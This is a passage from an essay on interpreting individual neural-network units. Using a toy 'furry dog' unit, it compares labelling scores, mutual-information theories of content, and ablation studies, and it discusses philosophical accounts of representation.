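| Difference between the two averages | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Only five of the 18 passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, intersection over union, and the F1-score, which always ranks concepts in the same order as intersection over union. Most of the failures involved units that rarely fire. For these units, pictures where the unit is silent and the concept is absent far outnumber the rest, as the beaches do for U.

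The class selectivity index was not among the 18, but we can run the second test on U by hand. If we add 190 random wrong labels to "furry dog", U's average activation on the labelled pictures drops from 1 to 0.5, and its average on the others stays at 0. The index is then 0.5/0.5 = 1, the same as before we added the wrong labels.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on units with known functions, such as the output units of a classifier, to see which scores rank correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation did best with 0.88, while intersection over union got 0.81, accuracy 0.72 and precision among firing inputs 0.67. Although accuracy was one of the less useful scores in this test, it needed the fewest pictures for a stable estimate in simulations by Yan and colleagues.

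A good score must pass both tests, but Oikarinen and colleagues don't claim that passing is enough, and their analysis shows why it can't be. Nearly all the scores in the literature, including the five that passed, depend only on the unit's activation and the concept's presence in each picture. "Furry dog" and "collar" therefore tie on all of these scores, as they did on mutual information.

Newer labelling studies do not always use the recommended scores. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) confirms a label if the neuron is active for at least 80% of new pictures of the concept, and 32 of 64 neurons met this standard. One of them, labelled "snowy mountain", was active for 95% of snowy mountain pictures but also for 52.57% of other pictures. If 1% of the pictures in a collection showed a snowy mountain, fewer than 2% of the pictures that activated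 the neuron would show one. The study reports both figures and a statistical test for whether the responses differ, but a label can be very poor even when the difference is significant.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) sensibly points out that some neurons may have no well-defined function to describe. It checks a proposed concept by testing whether pictures of it strongly activate the neuron. For U, "poodle with visible fur" would pass. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) measures a neuron's average activation on images generated from its label, notes that this does not assess specificity, and adds two scores, one of which measures how well the neuron separates the generated images from random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues had warned that evaluations based on generated images favour labels that are too narrow, because the prompts don't fully record which pictures contain the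 concept.

### One neuron and four kinds of text

In the studies so far, people compared labels on a fixed collection. Changing the collection can also change which labels people think of. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, gave BERT, an early language model from Google, 624,712 sentences from four sources and looked at which ones most strongly activated individual neurons in its last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those asking what a song means. Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with a date and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described characters taking things out of bags and pockets.

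To check that they weren't imagining patterns, two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained a neuron's top sentences or a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 14% of the random ones. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences from each source occupy their own region of the network's activity space, and similar sentences lie close together within a region. The sentences at the far end of a region in any direction will therefore probably resemble each other. This makes a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences weak evidence that the neuron is related to that pattern.

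Some patterns did appear in more than one dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 27.0% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the question-answering passages, but for only 7.4% in both.

The top ten sentences are not enough to conclude that neuron 221 has three contents, or none. Looking at them is like computing precision among firing inputs with a very high threshold, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that this kind of evidence can't show that a label is too broad. It also doesn't show what the neuron does with the other hundreds of thousands of sentences. A description that nobody thought of might fit the songs, the dates and the pockets.

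*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its own results may escape the illusion. It studies neurons that promote one particular next word, which are likely to behave more consistently than most neurons. It also uses a collection of many smaller datasets, and the top examples for each neuron came from at least two of them. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest responses were confined to one kind of text.

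Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, instead describes the collection exactly and measures how much the results depend on it. He studies neurons in a language model that writes code. To measure their response to a Python construct such as the "for" loop, he generates prompts that contain it and samples everything else in them, such as variable names and nesting, at the rates found in a large body of public code. He then subtracts the response to prompts in which the same word has another use, for instance in a comment. Finally, he repeats this with fresh prompts to see how much the results vary by chance.

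Wilam also tested the effect of changing the proportions in which the surrounding features occur. The typical profile of responses moved 2.34 times as far as it did between two fresh draws from the same distribution. So even with careful controls, the responses depend on the reference distribution by more than the noise. Stating the distribution lets other people repeat the measurement, though someone still has to choose it.

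### Holding fur fixed

Wilam's subtraction keeps the word the same and changes its role. The same idea for U would be to keep fur the same and ask whether dogs still make a difference. *Conditional mutual information* measures this. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about U from learning C, for someone who already knows D:

I(U;C|D) = H(U|D) − H(U|C,D)

In the original collection, the conditional entropy of U was 0.2695 bits given "fur" and 0.0573 bits given "dog". Learning about the other property removes all of what is left, because U fires on exactly the furry dogs. Hence

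I(U;dog|fur) = 0.2695 − 0 = 0.270 bits

I(U;fur|dog) = 0.0573 − 0 = 0.057 bits

This narrows the choice a little. The second figure would be zero if U's link with fur were only a side effect of dogs being furry, and the first would be zero if U's link with dogs were only a side effect of its link with fur. Neither is zero, so U is sensitive to both properties.

Although 0.270 is nearly five times 0.057, the gap doesn't show that U is mainly about dogs. The size of each figure depends on how many pictures separate the two properties, and the original collection has 100 furry things that aren't dogs but only 10 dogs without visible fur. In the swapped collection, the two figures trade places.

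The positive value for fur doesn't rule out "dog" as the content either. Suppose U represents dogs, but the earlier layers can recognise a dog only by its fur. U would then miss the ten dogs without visible fur, and I(U;fur|dog) would be the observed 0.057 bits. U's failure to fire for those ten dogs is a mistake if it represents "dog" but correct if it represents "furry dog". Any theory that allows for error has to let a representation depend on something other than what it represents, so a dependence on fur can't by itself show that U is about fur.

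The method can't separate collars from furry dogs if all furry dogs, and only furry dogs, wear collars, because anyone who knows whether one is present also knows whether the other is. Both conditional figures are therefore zero. A careless reader could take them to mean that U has no link with furry dogs beyond collars and no link with collars beyond furry dogs.

### Sensitivity, specificity and invariance

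Pohl and colleagues build conditional measures like these into a framework for deciding how good the evidence is that a neural response represents something. They write r for the response, s for the feature it may represent and n for any other features in the analysis. Three of their four dimensions concern the relation between the response and the features:

sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

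invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

Sensitivity is high when one can infer the feature from the response, and specificity is high when one can infer the response from the feature. Both terms have different meanings in medical testing. Invariance is high when, once the feature's value is fixed, the response does not depend on the other features.

The framework also shows what a decoder measures. A decoder for "dog" that reads U and gives correct probabilities would give 100% when U fires and 1/81 when it doesn't. Its average logarithmic loss, which is a penalty for giving low probabilities to what turns out to be true, is 0.078 bits, compared with 0.722 bits for someone who knows only that a fifth of the pictures show dogs. The reduction is 89%, which is U's sensitivity to "dog". A decoder that reads a whole layer of units may miss some of the information about "dog", so it gives only a lower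 bound on the layer's sensitivity. If "dog" is easier to decode than "fur", Pohl and colleagues would want to rule out that the decoder for "fur" was worse. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a property can also be decodable without the network using it. The ripeness that spilled over into a second brain area was similar.

For "dog" and "fur", U's sensitivity and specificity are the shares of entropy from the original calculation. Invariance is new, and the table takes fur as the other feature for "dog" and dogs as the other feature for "fur":

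| Hypothesis | Sensitivity | Specificity | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Fur | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Furry dog | 1 | 1 | no variation left |
| Collar | 1 | 1 | no variation left |

The zero for "dog" is compatible with 0.89 and 0.92 because invariance is a share of the variation left once we know whether there is a dog, and that share can be zero even when little variation is left. Here only 0.057 bits of U's behaviour remain unexplained, but fur explains all of it. The problem is worse in an artificial network with no randomness. If n includes everything else about the picture, n and s together determine the activation, so invariance is zero for every concept that leaves any variation. In a brain, noise prevents this. Anyone who uses the measure on a network should therefore choose a few specific features for n and look at the number of bits as well as the ratio.

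For "furry dog", the invariance formula divides zero by zero because the concept leaves nothing for other features to explain. No concept could fit better, which is a reason to prefer "furry dog" to both "dog" and "fur" as a description of when U fires, although "collar" fits equally well.

Pohl and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If the apples in their example are red when ripe and green when unripe, a response to colour would look like a response to ripeness. They recommend using a variety that can be green even when ripe, so that the experimenter can vary colour and ripeness independently. Studies of how animals represent number similarly change the number of dots in a display while holding constant their density, shape or total area.

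If a unit met all three standards on a well-designed set of pictures, we would know that it responds to the feature, that little else drives it, and that the rival features in the analysis don't explain the link. That would be a good reason to drop those rivals as descriptions of its responses. But meeting the standards would not rule out features that nobody varied, or features that nobody can vary independently, such as dogs and undetached dog-parts. It also would not show which of the unit's representations are mistaken. Pohl and colleagues don't expect sensitivity to reach 1 even for a genuine representation. They note that someone who is bad at telling trees apart may represent a tree as a beech and often be wrong, but tree species may still be the feature to which that representation is most sensitive.

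Their fourth dimension, functionality, is whether later processing uses the response as information about the feature. They argue that no measure of statistical dependence can establish this, because use is causal, and that the best evidence comes from changing the response directly and measuring the effects downstream.

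## Can the concept with the highest score be taken as the content?

Pohl and colleagues treat statistical dependence as evidence about what a state represents. Other writers go further and hold that a state's content is whatever has the strongest statistical link to it. Dretske's earlier theory required a perfect correlation, which real states hardly ever have. These theories only require a state to correlate better with its referent than with anything else. A unit that fires for most dogs and a few foxes could then represent dogs and misrepresent the foxes as dogs.

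### Four versions of the idea

Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, proposes that a concept in the mind represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, whatever caused it on a particular occasion. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, set out his theory as two conditions. A state u represents c only if

P(u|c) > P(u|c′) for every rival concept c′

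P(c|u) > P(c|u′) for every rival state u′

The upper line is the concept condition, and the lower line is the state condition. The concept condition compares things in the world, so dogs must produce the state more reliably than wolves or fat cats do. The state condition compares the brain's states, so a dog must be more probable given this state than given any other. A brain might also have a state that occurs with all kinds of mammals, but most reliably with dogs. That state meets the concept condition but doesn't represent dogs, because a dog is less probable given that state than given the brain's dog state.

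These comparisons come from pointwise mutual information, which for u and c is log₂ [P(u|c) / P(u)]. When two concepts are compared for the same state, P(u) is the same for both, so the concept with the higher P(u|c) also has the higher pointwise value. P(c) cancels from the state condition in the same way.

Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, holds that neural responses are about whatever they depend on most "under all stimulus conditions". He also requires a causal connection, because with correlation alone some responses would have odd referents. If two people look at the same cat, for example, their brain states may correlate better with each other than with the cat.

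Eliasmith explains error by comparing what a neuron's activity depends on most across all conditions with what it depends on most at the moment. For example, one neuron in the blowfly's visual system responds to horizontal motion, but it also responds as if something were moving when an experimenter flashes several stimuli in quick succession. Its activity at that moment depends most on the flashes, so they are its referent. But across all conditions it depends most on velocity, so the neuron misrepresents the flashes as having a velocity. Similarly, if "dog" is U's best match across all conditions and U fires at a fox, U misrepresents the fox as a dog.

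The philosopher Robert Rupert keeps only the concept condition and applies it only to natural kinds, such as biological species. As Artiga and Sebastián describe his theory, a state represents the kind whose members are most effective at causing that state.

Heemskerk calls his theory maxMI, for maximal mutual information, and argues that parts of neuroscience already rely on it implicitly. According to the theory, a representation's content is whichever candidate shares the most mutual information with it. He restricts the comparison in three ways. Later parts of the system must be able to use the representation's possible values, and the senses must be able to tell each candidate's possible values apart. The set of candidates also depends on the function of the subsystem that contains the representation. Following the philosopher Robert Cummins, he takes a part's function to be roughly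 what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system, regardless of the part's history.

Heemskerk illustrates the theory with an imaginary neuron that helps people recognise faces. Of the three candidates, the distance between the eyes scores highest (1.147), followed by the width of the mouth (0.451) and the distance between the ears (0.230). The highest score can't be right, because it can't exceed the neuron's entropy, and a neuron that is active 10% of the time has an entropy of only 0.469 bits. Heemskerk calls the figures dummy data, and the theory doesn't depend on them.

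### Pointwise and average scores

Usher's conditions compare pointwise values, each for one state and one concept, while Heemskerk compares averages over all the combinations. This choice can change the result. Suppose 40 of the 190 furry dogs in the original collection are poodles, and the collection has no other poodles.

| Concept | P(U fires given concept) | Pointwise value when U fires (bits) | Average mutual information (bits) |
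|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.95 | 2.32 | 0.644 |
| Fur | 0.655 | 1.79 | 0.432 |
| Furry dog | 1 | 2.40 | 0.701 |
| Collar | 1 | 2.40 | 0.701 |
| Poodle | 1 | 2.40 | 0.101 |

"Poodle" scores as high as "furry dog" on the pointwise measure because U fires at every poodle. Its average score is much lower because a picture without a poodle may still show one of the other 150 furry dogs.

Pointwise values favour narrow concepts for a simple reason. If A and B don't overlap, then

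P(u|A or B) = w P(u|A) + (1 − w) P(u|B)

where w is A's share of the two groups combined. A weighted average can't exceed the larger of the numbers that go into it. This gives Usher a neat answer to the disjunction problem, since "dog or fox" can never beat "dog" if dogs produce the state more reliably than foxes do. But "dog" is itself a combination of poodles, beagles and many other breeds. By the same arithmetic, at least one breed will always do as well as "dog" or better. We could go on dividing until we reached a single picture.

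If every concept may compete, U has no content on this theory, because "furry dog", "collar" and "poodle" all tie at 1 and the concept condition requires an outright winner. The state condition also causes a problem if the network has another unit that fires only at poodles. A dog is then certain when either unit fires, so neither can represent dogs.

Weissglass (2020), in *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*, offers another causal theory built from information-theoretic tools, which he presents as a solution to the problems of error and disjunction. Information theorists usually measure the surprise of an event as −log₂ of its probability. On that measure, the amount by which U's firing reduces the surprise of finding a dog is

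log₂ p(dog|U fires) − log₂ p(dog) = 2.32 bits

which is the pointwise value again. The surprise of a furry dog falls from 2.40 bits to zero, and the surprise of a poodle falls from 4.64 bits to 2.25. The reduction is 2.40 bits in both cases, so picking the greatest reduction would also require some restriction on the candidates.

Average scores avoid the drift towards narrow concepts, but they bring back the problem of swapping on and off. V, the unit that is silent exactly where U fires, has the same average scores as U. On maxMI, both units carry the most information about whether there is a furry dog, but the averages don't show whether V's firing or its silence means that there is one.

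A shorter list of candidates would help with both measures. If the list contains only "dog", "cat" and "horse", "dog" easily scores highest. Rupert's restriction to natural kinds seems to exclude both collars and furry dogs, but it may well keep "poodle", which scores 1, compared with 0.95 for "dog". Artiga and Sebastián report that he counts any kind that is useful in a successful science, as long as the science doesn't itself rely on representation, and geneticists study dog breeds.

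The choice of pictures affects both measures too. In the swapped collection, which has 100 dogs without visible fur and 10 other furry things, U fires at 65.5% of dogs and 95% of furry things. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, suggests measuring in a neutral context, assuming that conditions favouring one option will balance those favouring another. For U, the most neutral collection is the one with 55 dogs without visible fur and 55 furry things that aren't dogs, and the two labels tie there.

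### False alarms and mimics

Artiga and Sebastián make four objections to these theories. One is that the theories allow for some, but not all, of the errors a representation can make.

The theories allow for many false alarms. A bird that often mistakes harmless things for cats may live longer than one that waits to be sure. Suppose its cat state occurs in 90% of encounters with a cat and in 30% of encounters with anything else, and only 1% of its encounters are with cats. The bird then has 33 false alarms for every correct alarm. But "cat" still scores higher than "not a cat" on the concept condition, because 0.9 is greater than 0.3. Eliasmith proves that the result depends only on which of these two probabilities is larger, not on how common cats are.

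Mimics are a harder case. The dronefly is a harmless insect that looks like a honeybee, so predators tend to leave it alone. Artiga and Sebastián suppose that bees make up 40% of these insects and droneflies 60%, and that a predator's warning state occurs with 60% of the bees it meets and 60% of the droneflies. The state then occurs with a bee in 24% of encounters and with a dronefly in 36%. If it represents bees, it is wrong 60% of the time. But "bee" doesn't meet the concept condition, because the state occurs equally often with each kind of insect, so "bee" ties with "dronefly". Once mimics are common, bees might even evolve to look less like typical bees. Droneflies would then produce the state more reliably than bees, and "dronefly" would score higher than "bee".

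Artiga and Sebastián also object that, on a theory like this, killing some bees could change what an animal's state represents. This is true of average mutual information but not of the concept condition, since the surviving bees would still produce the state 60% of the time. Suppose bees make up 4% of everything the predator meets and droneflies 6%, and nothing else produces the state. The average mutual information is then 0.067 bits for "bee" and 0.108 bits for "dronefly". If the insects swap frequencies, their scores swap too.

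Rupert is willing to accept some results of this kind. He discusses females who choose mates using a state that correlates better with males of another species than with males of their own, and at one point he seems to suggest that the state represents those other males. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this would leave the behaviour unexplained. If the predator's state represents droneflies, which are harmless food, it doesn't explain why the predator leaves them alone. The reply is strong because a content should help to explain what an animal does.

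Another possibility is that the state represents anything that looks like a bee, which might be right for a simple animal. But people can think about bees in particular, even if they live somewhere with more droneflies and often confuse the two.

The same problem could arise in a network with toy dogs. If we add ten pictures of furry toy dogs to the original collection and U fires at all of them, "toy dog" scores 1 on the concept condition, against 0.95 for "dog", although U fires at 19 real dogs for every toy. The average mutual information between "toy dog" and U is only about 0.02 bits, so maxMI would not choose it. It would probably choose something like "dog-shaped and furry", which also fits the toys and leaves U with no errors.

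### Contents too close to the senses

Artiga and Sebastián give the example of a group of neurons in the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that responds to faces. These neurons fire when someone sees a face, but they probably correlate even better with earlier activity in the thalamus, which relays visual signals. A theory that identifies content with whatever correlates best would then imply that the neurons represent activity in the thalamus. U has the same problem. By the data-processing inequality, no concept can score higher than the picture, and the layer before U also reaches that maximum.

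Sebastián and Artiga use this against Usher in *Information and Metacognition*. When someone sees a red object moving, separate brain states represent its colour and its motion, and a later state combines them. Sebastián and Artiga argue that the later state correlates at least as well with the motion state as with red moving objects. This seems doubtful, because the motion state also occurs with moving objects of other colours, but the argument would work if it used the colour and motion states together. People also have thoughts about their own mental states. If correlation alone determines content, it is hard to see what distinguishes such a thought from a state that is about a red object and merely has an earlier state among its causes.

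Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and Categories*, agrees that the highest dependence is probably with another internal state, and he calls the result "a kind of solipsism". To avoid this, he excludes any cause that belongs to the computational description of the system. When someone reaches for a pen, for example, one part of the brain predicts the feedback that the moving arm will send. The prediction correlates best with that feedback, but the feedback is also a state of the nervous system, so he excludes it. The prediction is then about the position of the arm.

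For U, this rule would exclude the activations of earlier layers. Artiga and Sebastián think the rule excludes too much, because some brain states do represent other states of the brain or the body. (Eliasmith allows for a few unusual cases, such as someone thinking about a live scan of their own brain.) Artiga and Sebastián also think it excludes too little, because it leaves in things outside the system, such as photons and face-like objects. They also worry that the rule may be circular. If computations are operations on representations, as many people define them, we would need to know what the states represent before we could apply the rule.

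Eliasmith considers why a brain state represents a dog rather than the photons that travel from the dog to the eye. Part of his answer is that a dog can also be heard, smelled and touched, so no set of photons accounts for everything the state depends on. He thinks it is simpler to say that the state represents the dog than to list the photons, sound waves and odour molecules that come from it. He also points out that people attribute properties to the referent, such as being vicious, that make sense for dogs but not for photons.

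The point about several senses is at least partly statistical, but it doesn't help with U, because U's network receives only pictures. The other replies appeal to simplicity and to how the system uses the state. These may be good reasons to choose the dog, but they don't support the claim that the dog has the highest score.

Rupert's restriction doesn't clearly help either. If photons and early brain states count as natural kinds, the problem remains. If they don't, the restriction implies that no state can represent them, but Artiga and Sebastián think some states do.

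### Shared contents and ambiguous states

A single state sometimes seems to represent more than one thing, and several states sometimes seem to represent the same thing. Artiga and Sebastián argue that a theory that selects only the highest-scoring candidate as the content has trouble with both cases.

Their example of ambiguity comes from colour vision. Two mixtures of light can have different wavelengths but produce the same response in the visual system. One would expect the response to represent both mixtures. But if one mixture is even slightly more likely to produce the response, the concept condition excludes the other.

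The state condition causes the problem with shared contents. A baby watching and listening to a moving object may have one brain state that represents the object's path by sight and another that represents it by sound. If the path is more probable given the visual state than given the auditory one, then under the state condition only the visual state can represent it. Experiments should settle whether babies benefit from this duplication, and a theory of content shouldn't rule it out in advance. In a network, an exact copy of U would stop both units from representing anything, since neither could score higher than the other.

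MaxMI avoids the problem with copies because it finds the best match for each state separately, so two states can have the same one. It also handles the mammal example without the state condition. If "mammal" is on the list of candidates, a unit that fires at all mammals and nothing else will have more mutual information with "mammal" than with "dog".

Ambiguity is more difficult. Rupert says that a state can represent several kinds if they produce it about equally often, no other kind produces it much more often, and there is a substantial gap between them and the rest. Artiga and Sebastián object that a predator's state could meet this standard just because the predator confuses bees with droneflies. That confusion wouldn't make the state ambiguous, since it could represent bees and be wrong about half the time.

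Average scores have the same problem when "bee or dronefly" is a candidate. In the example where bees make up 4% of encounters and droneflies 6%, this combination scores 0.230 bits, compared with 0.067 for "bee" and 0.108 for "dronefly". The equivalent combination would be the right answer for the two mixtures of light. But a predator that is trying to avoid bees makes a mistake when it takes a dronefly for a bee, and if the content were "bee or dronefly", every such mistake would count as a correct representation.

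Eliasmith thinks some combinations of this kind are not a problem. Suppose someone can't distinguish cats from dogs and calls them all "dogs". By her own standards, he says, she makes no mistake in calling a cat a dog, because her state depends on both animals under all conditions. Other people's states depend on dogs alone, so she is wrong by their standards. That seems a reasonable way to describe a network whose labels come from people. But if we judge U by the standards of the people who labelled the pictures, the statistics that make it wrong describe their states rather than U's.

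Isaac doesn't have to choose one concept as the content, because his account gives a state a list of pointwise values instead of a single referent. Two units can have the same list, one unit can be informative about both mixtures of light, and information about the thalamus doesn't rule out information about the face. But if someone asks whether U is about dogs or furry dogs, the account gives 2.32 bits for dogs and 2.40 bits for furry dogs, with no reason to choose either.

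### Why does the state represent anything?

Artiga and Sebastián's final objection is that these theories choose between contents without explaining why a state has any content at all. Every effect carries information about its causes, so every state that varies has a best match. A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero, so that it affects nothing else in the network, still has a highest-scoring concept. They suggest that adding more information theory can't fix this, because far more states carry information than represent anything.

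They are right about the score, but some of its defenders don't rely on the score alone. Eliasmith describes a brain state that always occurs when something blue is in view, but which the brain never uses to pick out blue things. An observer could learn about blue things from it, but he thinks it would be odd to say that the state means "blue" to the system. Heemskerk defines a representation as something with content that mediates between a system's inputs and outputs, and he counts only the values that later parts of the system can use. Both can therefore exclude the unit with zero weights, because they consider what happens after the unit fires, which its mutual information with dogs doesn't measure.

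### What function leaves for information to do

Artiga and Sebastián suggest adding function to these theories, or even replacing information with function. They ask what the correlation still contributes if a state has the function of representing something distant but correlates better with something nearby.

Usher is reluctant to add function, at least where it depends on evolutionary history. He describes an experiment in which monkeys first learned to sort pictures into cats and dogs, and then learned to sort them by another feature (his example is having long legs). Some neurons that had responded to cats changed to respond to the new category. Usher argues that a theory based on history should probably imply that those neurons still represented cats, whereas a statistical theory more naturally implies that they now represented long-legged animals. This objection doesn't apply to Heemskerk's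 account, in which a part's function depends on what it contributes now.

A function of that kind can restrict the candidates. If the predator's warning state helps it avoid stings, we could drop "dronefly" and "bee-looking thing" from the list, because neither is what the predator needs to avoid. "Bee" then has the highest score, but only because we removed the (higher-scoring) "dronefly", which has 0.108 bits to its 0.067. The function therefore determines the content here, contrary to the original ranking by score.

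Considering function can also favour content about things outside the system over content about sensory input. Heemskerk concentrates on abilities that involve external things, such as recognising faces and objects, so his candidates are naturally features of faces and objects. But a pattern of pixels also helps to explain how a network recognises dogs. Anyone who wants to leave the pattern off U's list needs a reason other than its score, which is the highest possible.

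Mutual information is more useful when the remaining candidates are alike. The eyes, ears and mouth in Heemskerk's example are all parts of a face, and any of the three measurements could help someone recognise it. Knowing what the neuron is for doesn't tell us which one it represents, so we have to measure. Similarly, if U helps a network sort animals into dogs, cats and horses, mutual information can show that U is associated with dogs. Researchers do something close to this when they compare several hypotheses about a neuron.

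"Dog" and "furry dog" could both help to explain how the network labels dogs, so explanatory usefulness doesn't settle the choice between them. If both are candidates, "furry dog" has the higher score, at 0.701 bits, and U is right about all thousand pictures. If we exclude "furry dog" because the network is supposed to recognise dogs whether or not their fur is visible, U represents dogs and missed ten of them. U therefore counts as having made those ten mistakes only if function overrides the higher score.

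Heemskerk thinks that indeterminate content should worry us only if it prevents us from explaining what the system can do. By that standard, it may not matter whether U represents dogs or undetached dog-parts, since the two never occur separately. But ten pictures in the collection show a dog that isn't furry, so whether U represents "dog" or "furry dog" affects where an engineer would look for the cause of a mistake.

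## Does the way later layers use a unit settle what it is about?

A unit can be highly informative about dogs even if the rest of the network doesn't use it. The usual way to test whether the network uses a unit is to *ablate* it, which means removing it or fixing its activation (often at zero), and see how the output changes. From 2018 onwards, several groups ablated units with high selectivity scores and found that many mattered less than expected from their scores.

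### Removing selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, computed the class selectivity index of each unit in several image classifiers, then ablated units and measured how much the network's performance fell. Selective and unselective units were about equally important. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the more selective units tended to matter less, with a rank correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and importance. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers.

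Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that removing one unit barely changes overall accuracy, but found that it significantly reduced accuracy on a few classes. Leavitt and Morcos note that the class that lost accuracy was not always the one the unit was selective for, and that gains on other classes could hide the loss.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a scene classifier. For each class, they ranked the units of one late layer by how much removing them reduced the network's accuracy at telling that class from all the others, on a test where guessing is right half the time. Removing the 20 most important units cut accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the 492 least important reduced it by only 3.6%. But removing those 492 also cut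 accuracy over all the classes to 2.1%, compared with 0.27% for guessing, so they evidently mattered for other classes. The experiment shows that a network can depend on a small group of units for one class. Because the units were ranked by the effect of removing them, it doesn't show that a unit's label predicts which class will lose accuracy.

A small effect doesn't prove that a unit is irrelevant either. If a network has an exact copy of U and outputs "dog" whenever U or the copy fires, removing only one of them changes nothing, but the network never answers "dog" once both are removed. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports a pair like this in a classifier of handwritten digits, which misclassified a large share of the sixes only when both units were removed. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit in a language model that distinguishes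 function words, such as "the", from content words. Ablating it changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, or about 0.0014 bits. The paper attributes this to many units carrying the same feature, and recommends removing the feature from all of them at once.

Leavitt and Morcos had a different worry about ablation. It shows what happens when a unit disappears from a network whose training assumed it would be there, but not whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. So they changed the training, by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

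loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. In one network, setting α to −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22, and accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. In another, the researchers cut selectivity by a factor of about 20, and accuracy changed by only about 2%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in the first network even at the smallest positive α they tried, and accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5. They also checked whether the networks had moved the selectivity into combinations of units, but the most selective combination they could find had become less selective too.

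A network can therefore learn to recognise dogs even if its units are much less selective, but a network that has a dog-selective unit may still use it.

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, also found that selective units are not necessarily important. They looked for face-, body- and scene-selective units in 35 trained networks. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to each of five other kinds of picture, by a strict statistical standard. They then used the networks' activations to predict brain scans of people looking at photographs, fitting the predictions on 485 pictures and testing them on 515 others. The predictions hardly changed when they removed the selective units, but became much worse when they used only those units.

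That result is about what an outside investigator needs to predict brain activity. Hu and colleagues cite it as evidence about "task importance", but Dipani and Ratan Murty did not test whether the networks need their face units to recognise faces. Another of their findings bears more directly on what a unit represents. The body-selective units seemed to give disproportionate weight to surface cues such as exposed skin, so the label "body" may have the same problem as the label "dog" on U.

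Other work finds that networks do use such units, at least in groups. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, report that removing units selective for one category produced selective and separable recognition deficits. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model in which suppressing the most face-selective units impaired face recognition. Artificially activating the face-selective region biased the model towards perceiving faces, whatever the picture showed.

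Whether later layers use a unit is therefore a separate question from how informative the unit is, and researchers can investigate it by intervening. The answer may be what mutual information scores lack for settling what the unit represents. Several philosophers have thought that what a state is for, or what later processes do with it, helps determine its content.

### Theories that make use part of content

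Dretske's later theory, as Buckner explains it, distinguishes two kinds of cause. When a bird pecks at a fly, a state in its brain triggers the peck. The *structuring cause* is the past learning that made this state lead to pecking rather than singing. Pecking when the state occurred brought food, so learning strengthened the connection. Learning gave the state control over pecking because the state indicated something, and Dretske holds that the state thereby acquired the function of indicating that thing. The content then helps explain the behaviour, since it is the reason the bird's brain has this connection.

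Training a network looks similar. It strengthens the connection from U to the output "dog" because U tends to fire when "dog" is the right answer. But a defender of the theory still has to say which of the things U indicated was responsible for that strengthening. Buckner objects that reinforcement learning can't distinguish between them, because it responds only to how well each one correlates with reward.

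Even the strict version of the theory, which counts only perfect correlations during learning, doesn't settle what U is about. If the original thousand pictures were the training set, then every picture that made U fire contained a dog, fur and a furry dog, as well as a collar in the version where all and only the furry dogs wear collars. All four have a probability of 1 given that U fired, so all four meet the theory's standard.

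For Ruth Millikan, a state's content depends on the part of the system that uses the state, which she calls its *consumer*. The content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that explains its past success. In one of her examples, a beaver slaps the water with its tail when it senses danger, and other beavers hear the slap and dive. Diving protects them only if there is danger, so the slap means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms.

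This also handles the case of the predator that confuses bees with droneflies. Avoiding the insect prevents a sting only when the insect is a bee, so the predator's warning state can represent bees no matter how common droneflies are.

Shea also asks what explains success, but he focuses more on how the system works internally. On his account, a state's content is the information it carries that explains how the system performs its task. The information must explain this directly, not just correlate with something else that does. Suppose a delivery robot avoids walls using an internal state that varies with its distance from them. If all the walls in the building are white, the state also carries information about white surfaces. But whiteness is relevant to collisions only through its correlation with walls, so the state represents the distance to a wall.

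These theories differ over what history a state needs to have content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* illustrates this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact duplicate of a living person. The duplicate has never learned anything and has no ancestors, so on a classical theory like Millikan's its states have no functions and no content. Shea accepts this for the first moments, but he thinks the duplicate's states would acquire content as it dealt with its surroundings and learned from feedback. He allows functions to come from learning and design as well as evolution, so a trained network's states can have them too.

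### The frog and the pellet

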